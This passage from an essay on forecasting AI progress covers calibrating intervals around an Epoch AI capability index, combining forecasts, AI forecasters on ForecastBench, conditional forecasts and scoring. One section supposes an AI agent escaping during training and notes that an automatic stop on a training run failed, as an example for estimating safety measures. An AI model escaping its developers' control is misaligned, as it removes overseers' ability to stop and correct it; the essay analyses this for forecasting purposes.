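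A score of 174 would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that growth had sped up or that one model was unusually strong. Epoch AI's trend line stands at 168 in mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1. A forecaster who started from the trend line instead of the record would expect 182 to 184 a year later.

Epoch AI's data can be used to test the simpler method of starting from the record. Six models set records between September 2024 and August 2025. Adding 14 points to each record gives a forecast for one year later. Five of the six forecasts are too high, by 0.1 to 2.5 points, and the other is too low by 1.0. A small overestimate is expected because each forecast starts just after a jump, while the date a year later can fall anywhere between jumps. The errors would likely be larger on new data, because the 14-point rate comes from the same data used in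 this test.

### How wide the interval should be

People often forecast ranges that are much too narrow. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024) roughly 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For half of the questions, readers had to give a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what percentage of other participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest.

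Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, found that at most half of the readers' 90% intervals for the contest could be right, whatever the outcome, so the intervals were too narrow. For example, if half of the readers say 40 to 60% and the others say 80 to 95%, no result can fall in both ranges. Any reader could have guaranteed being right by answering 0 to 100%. Carlini reports similar overconfidence on every question. The readers were volunteers, and nobody has graded their answers yet.

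Experts have sometimes done better. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, only one outcome fell outside the 90% intervals given by the 352 researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey. They had expected AI to have beaten people at the video game Angry Birds, and it had not. The article gives their forecasts less credit in light of the second survey, in 2022.

A forecaster with a record of her own can use it to decide how much to widen her intervals. For each past forecast, she divides the size of the miss by half the width of her interval:

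k = |outcome − median| / half-width

If the interval was symmetrical, the outcome was inside it when k is 1 or less. Suppose her last ten values of k are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.5. Only six outcomes were inside her intervals, but nine would have been if the intervals had been 1.6 times as wide. She should therefore make her next interval about 1.6 times as wide as she otherwise would. Ten cases give only a rough factor, and she should use fewer than ten if several went wrong for the same reason.

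For quantities that grow by multiplication, such as time horizons, she should measure misses as ratios. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* is a good example of publishing such a miss. Its author had expected time horizons on easy-to-check software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but he now estimates about 20 times, so he was wrong by a factor of five.

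The index example has no personal forecasting record to check against, but the index's past values are available. Epoch AI's 90% interval for 31 December 2026 is 166.2 to 176.3. The interval allows for measurement error and scatter around the trend line, but assumes that the trend continues, and the index has already broken its trend once. In June 2024, the highest score was 130. At the 6 points a year that Epoch AI finds for models without reasoning, it would have reached 136 by June 2025, but it reached 147.5.

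A second surprise of 11.5 points would put the record for September 2027 at about 194. If growth fell back to 6 points a year, the record would be 173. A break that has happened once in three and a half years is too common to leave outside a 90% interval, so 173 to 194 is a reasonable range around a median of 182, provided developers don't halt their work.

### Combining forecasts

In the 2022 tournament, the median of many forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's. It helps much less when the forecasters share a source. The effective number of sources is

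N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

where each s is one source's share of the evidence. In Costa's audit, where most results came from METR, the 16 sources were worth only 1.85 equal ones. A forecaster who collects five predictions and finds that four rely on METR's time horizons has shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and N is about 1.5. She should merge those four into one forecast before combining it with the fifth.

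When only two or three forecasts are left, their weights matter more than the choice of the median. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), each AI Futures Project member who worked on the forecast weighted three methods and combined them. A reader who distrusts one method can then see how much the result depends on it.

### AI systems as forecasters

An AI system can supply another forecast at little cost. The Forecasting Research Institute tests the accuracy of such forecasts with ForecastBench, a benchmark of 500 yes-or-no questions issued every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and software generates the others from data such as share prices and world records. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports results from late 2025 as Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty, where lower is better.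 Superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Several models had overtaken the median member of the public. If the trend continued, models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

Some of that accuracy came from the market's forecast, which GPT-4.5 mostly copied when it had access to it. Its answers typically differed from the market's by half a percentage point, and on 26 of 122 questions the two were identical.

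Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* raises further objections. The superforecasters answered their questions once, in 2024, while AI systems answer new ones, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. Many questions concern weather, sport or finance, where access to data matters more than judgement. Developers also enter many systems, so one may eventually beat the benchmark by chance. In early 2026, superforecasters still led clearly on the market questions, scoring 0.40 against 0.59 for the nearest AI system (lower is better).

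Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but Bastani and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness themselves, which is that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters answered no questions in common. The objections weaken claims that AI matches superforecasters more than the case for using AI at all, since a forecaster somewhat worse than the best can still improve a median if its errors differ from the others'.

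It is difficult to get independent forecasts from several models. Five models that copy the same market price add nothing to it, so a forecaster should withhold the price when she asks them and count similar answers as one. She should also be more careful with questions about safety practice. ForecastBench provides little evidence of how well a model can judge whether a company will keep a promise, because there are few past cases and the company's reasons are often private.

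### Allowing for a pause

The forecast of 182 assumes that development continues without a halt. Suppose instead that all the leading developers stop for six months. Half a year of growth adds 7 to 8 points to 167, which gives 174 to 175. If the forecaster puts the chance of such a halt at 20%, her weighted forecast is

0.8 × 182 + 0.2 × 174.5 = 180.5

The 20% figure is illustrative, and a halt of this kind would be far longer than OpenAI's pauses in 2026. At recent rates, a two-week stop reduces progress by about 0.6 of a point, which is less than the error in a single model's score. The effect might also be delayed, because companies could still release models they had already trained.

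The weighted average hides the difference between the two scenarios, so the forecaster should publish both. If a halt also halves the uncertainty, the halt scenario's interval is about 170 to 180. Weighting the two scenarios by their probabilities gives a 90% interval of roughly 171 to 193. The possibility of a halt barely changes the overall interval, but someone who knows in January that a halt has begun can use the lower forecast.

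### Conditional forecasts

Each scenario is a conditional forecast, a forecast of what happens if a stated condition holds. Conditional forecasts suit outcomes that people will try to change, because the forecast can be right however people respond. A reader of *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggested that many predictions that state no condition are really about a "default" course of events. When the condition is written down, readers don't have to guess what it is.

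Conditional forecasts are also more useful for decisions. As Sarma and colleagues explain, an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a particular action would change that chance. With two forecasts, such as 20% without a new rule and 8% with it, she can compare the options.

Comparing forecasts with and without a condition can mislead if the condition is itself a sign of danger. Suppose half of new models are risky. A risky model has a 60% chance of causing an incident, or 30% if its developer pauses first. For a safe model, the figures are 10% and 5%. If developers pause for 80% of the risky models and 10% of the safe ones, incidents will follow 27% of pauses but only 19% of releases without a pause. Pausing looks harmful, even though it halves the risk for both kinds of model. It would be better to hold the danger fixed by asking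 how likely an incident is, with and without a pause, after a model has failed a named test.

Conditional forecasts are also slower to build a track record. If the halt never happens, nobody can score the forecast that assumed it.

### When a developer changes its own categories

Questions about safety practice often rely on labels the developer controls. AI Digest's question on persuasion became void because OpenAI dropped the category. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's current ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra, which are "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for both biological and chemical capabilities and AI self-improvement. Of the four areas OpenAI rated in 2023, only cybersecurity appears there under its old name. At least two of the three changes came in the April 2025 revision, so they are closer to one event than to three, but a year-long question should still allow for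 another revision.

Suppose forecasters are predicting whether OpenAI will rate a model "Critical" for AI self-improvement by the end of 2027, and the question is void if OpenAI redefines the category first. If there is a 20% chance of that, and a 50% chance of the rating otherwise, the probabilities are 40% yes, 40% no and 20% void. The question writer could avoid a void result by naming an outside group to apply the old definition. They could also write a separate question about whether OpenAI will redefine the category.

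Even when a label stays the same, applying it can depend on the developer's judgement. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Days later, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met its threshold of a doubled rate of progress. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi objects that Anthropic could not be confident of this decision given METR's estimate. A forecasting question about Anthropic's decision would resolve as no, but one about METR's estimate would depend on whether the central figure or the upper limit counted. Questions based on outside measures therefore need exact criteria too.

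### A safety measure as a chain

A forecaster can break a question about safety practice into steps and multiply their probabilities. For example, if an AI agent has escaped during training, the question might be whether its developer will announce an automatic system for stopping such runs, introduce it on time and still be using it six months later.

| Step | Illustrative probability | Records that could supply a real one |
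|---|---|---|
| The developer announces the measure | 0.8 | Companies' reports on earlier incidents |
| It is in place on time, if announced | 0.6 | The change log of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| It is still in force six months later, if in place on time | 0.7 | Version histories of safety frameworks, and outside reviews |

The overall probability is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.336, or about 34%. Each step looks more likely than not, but the whole chain will probably fail. Someone who hears the announcement and forgets the other steps would be too optimistic, because the chance is still only 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, or 42%.

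The inputs are guesses, and small changes to all of them can shift the result considerably. Lowering each by 0.1 gives 21%, and raising each by 0.1 gives 50%. The Roadmap is a starting point for estimating the middle figure, since Anthropic met four of its first seven completed or retired goals on time or within a day. But seven goals that the company chose itself are weak evidence about a change to every training run. The last figure is even harder to estimate, because a published policy can stay the same after staff stop following it.

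Each probability must also be conditional on the earlier steps. A company that announces a measure under public pressure may set a date it can't meet, so its record of meeting deadlines could be a poor guide. The chain also doesn't cover whether the measure works. OpenAI's training run in September should have stopped automatically but didn't. If a measure that is still in force has an even chance of working when needed, the 34% falls to 17%.

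### Recording and scoring the forecast

Sarma and colleagues note that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge forecasters' calibration. Anyone can help by recording their forecasts, along with the date, conditions and reasons for each. Readers who answer Carlini's questionnaire can choose to receive their answers every January until 2030, which makes it harder to misremember what they predicted.

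Forecasters should also record what would prompt an early revision. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. If forecasters revise, they should keep the old number and score both, since the first may turn out to be closer. By November, Cotra's withdrawn forecast of time horizons had turned out closer than its replacement.

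Forecasters can use the Brier score for yes-or-no questions, scoring each step in the chain separately. If the developer announces the measure but introduces it late, the forecaster scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on the announcement and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 on the timing, and the last step isn't scored. The separate scores show that her error was about delivery.

A 90% interval needs a different score, or forecasters could always win by making it enormous. The usual one is

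score = width + 20 × (distance by which the outcome falls outside)

Lower scores are better. The interval of 173 to 194 scores 21 if the record falls inside it. A narrower interval of 179 to 185 scores 6 if the record is 182, but 6 + 20 × 3 = 66 if the record is 188, which is 3 above the interval. A forecaster who knows more can therefore get a better score with a narrow interval.

### Will the correction overshoot?

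Forecasters who read about past underestimates may already have raised their forecasts, and raising them again would then make them too high. Some evidence supports this. The forecasts on MATH were 37.6 points too low in 2022, but a year later Steinhardt's median was slightly too high. Adding the previous year's miss would have put his forecast above 100%. Respondents to the survey in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, and events have moved more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted.

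But not all forecasters have adjusted. LEAP's experts still expected too little progress on mathematics and programming in late 2025. Cotra overestimated progress on most benchmarks in 2025, then made a more cautious forecast of time horizons for 2026 that soon looked too low. Correcting for the last error can therefore fail whether the earlier forecast was too high or too low.

Widening an interval is less risky than moving its centre, because it protects against errors on both sides. A forecaster should move the centre only if she keeps missing in the same direction with her current method. She can use errors from before she changed her method to estimate how large a surprise can be, but not to decide which way to move the centre. On the Epoch index, the surprise of 2024 justifies an upper limit of 194 but not a median above 182, since five of the six more recent forecasts from the trend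 were already slightly too high.
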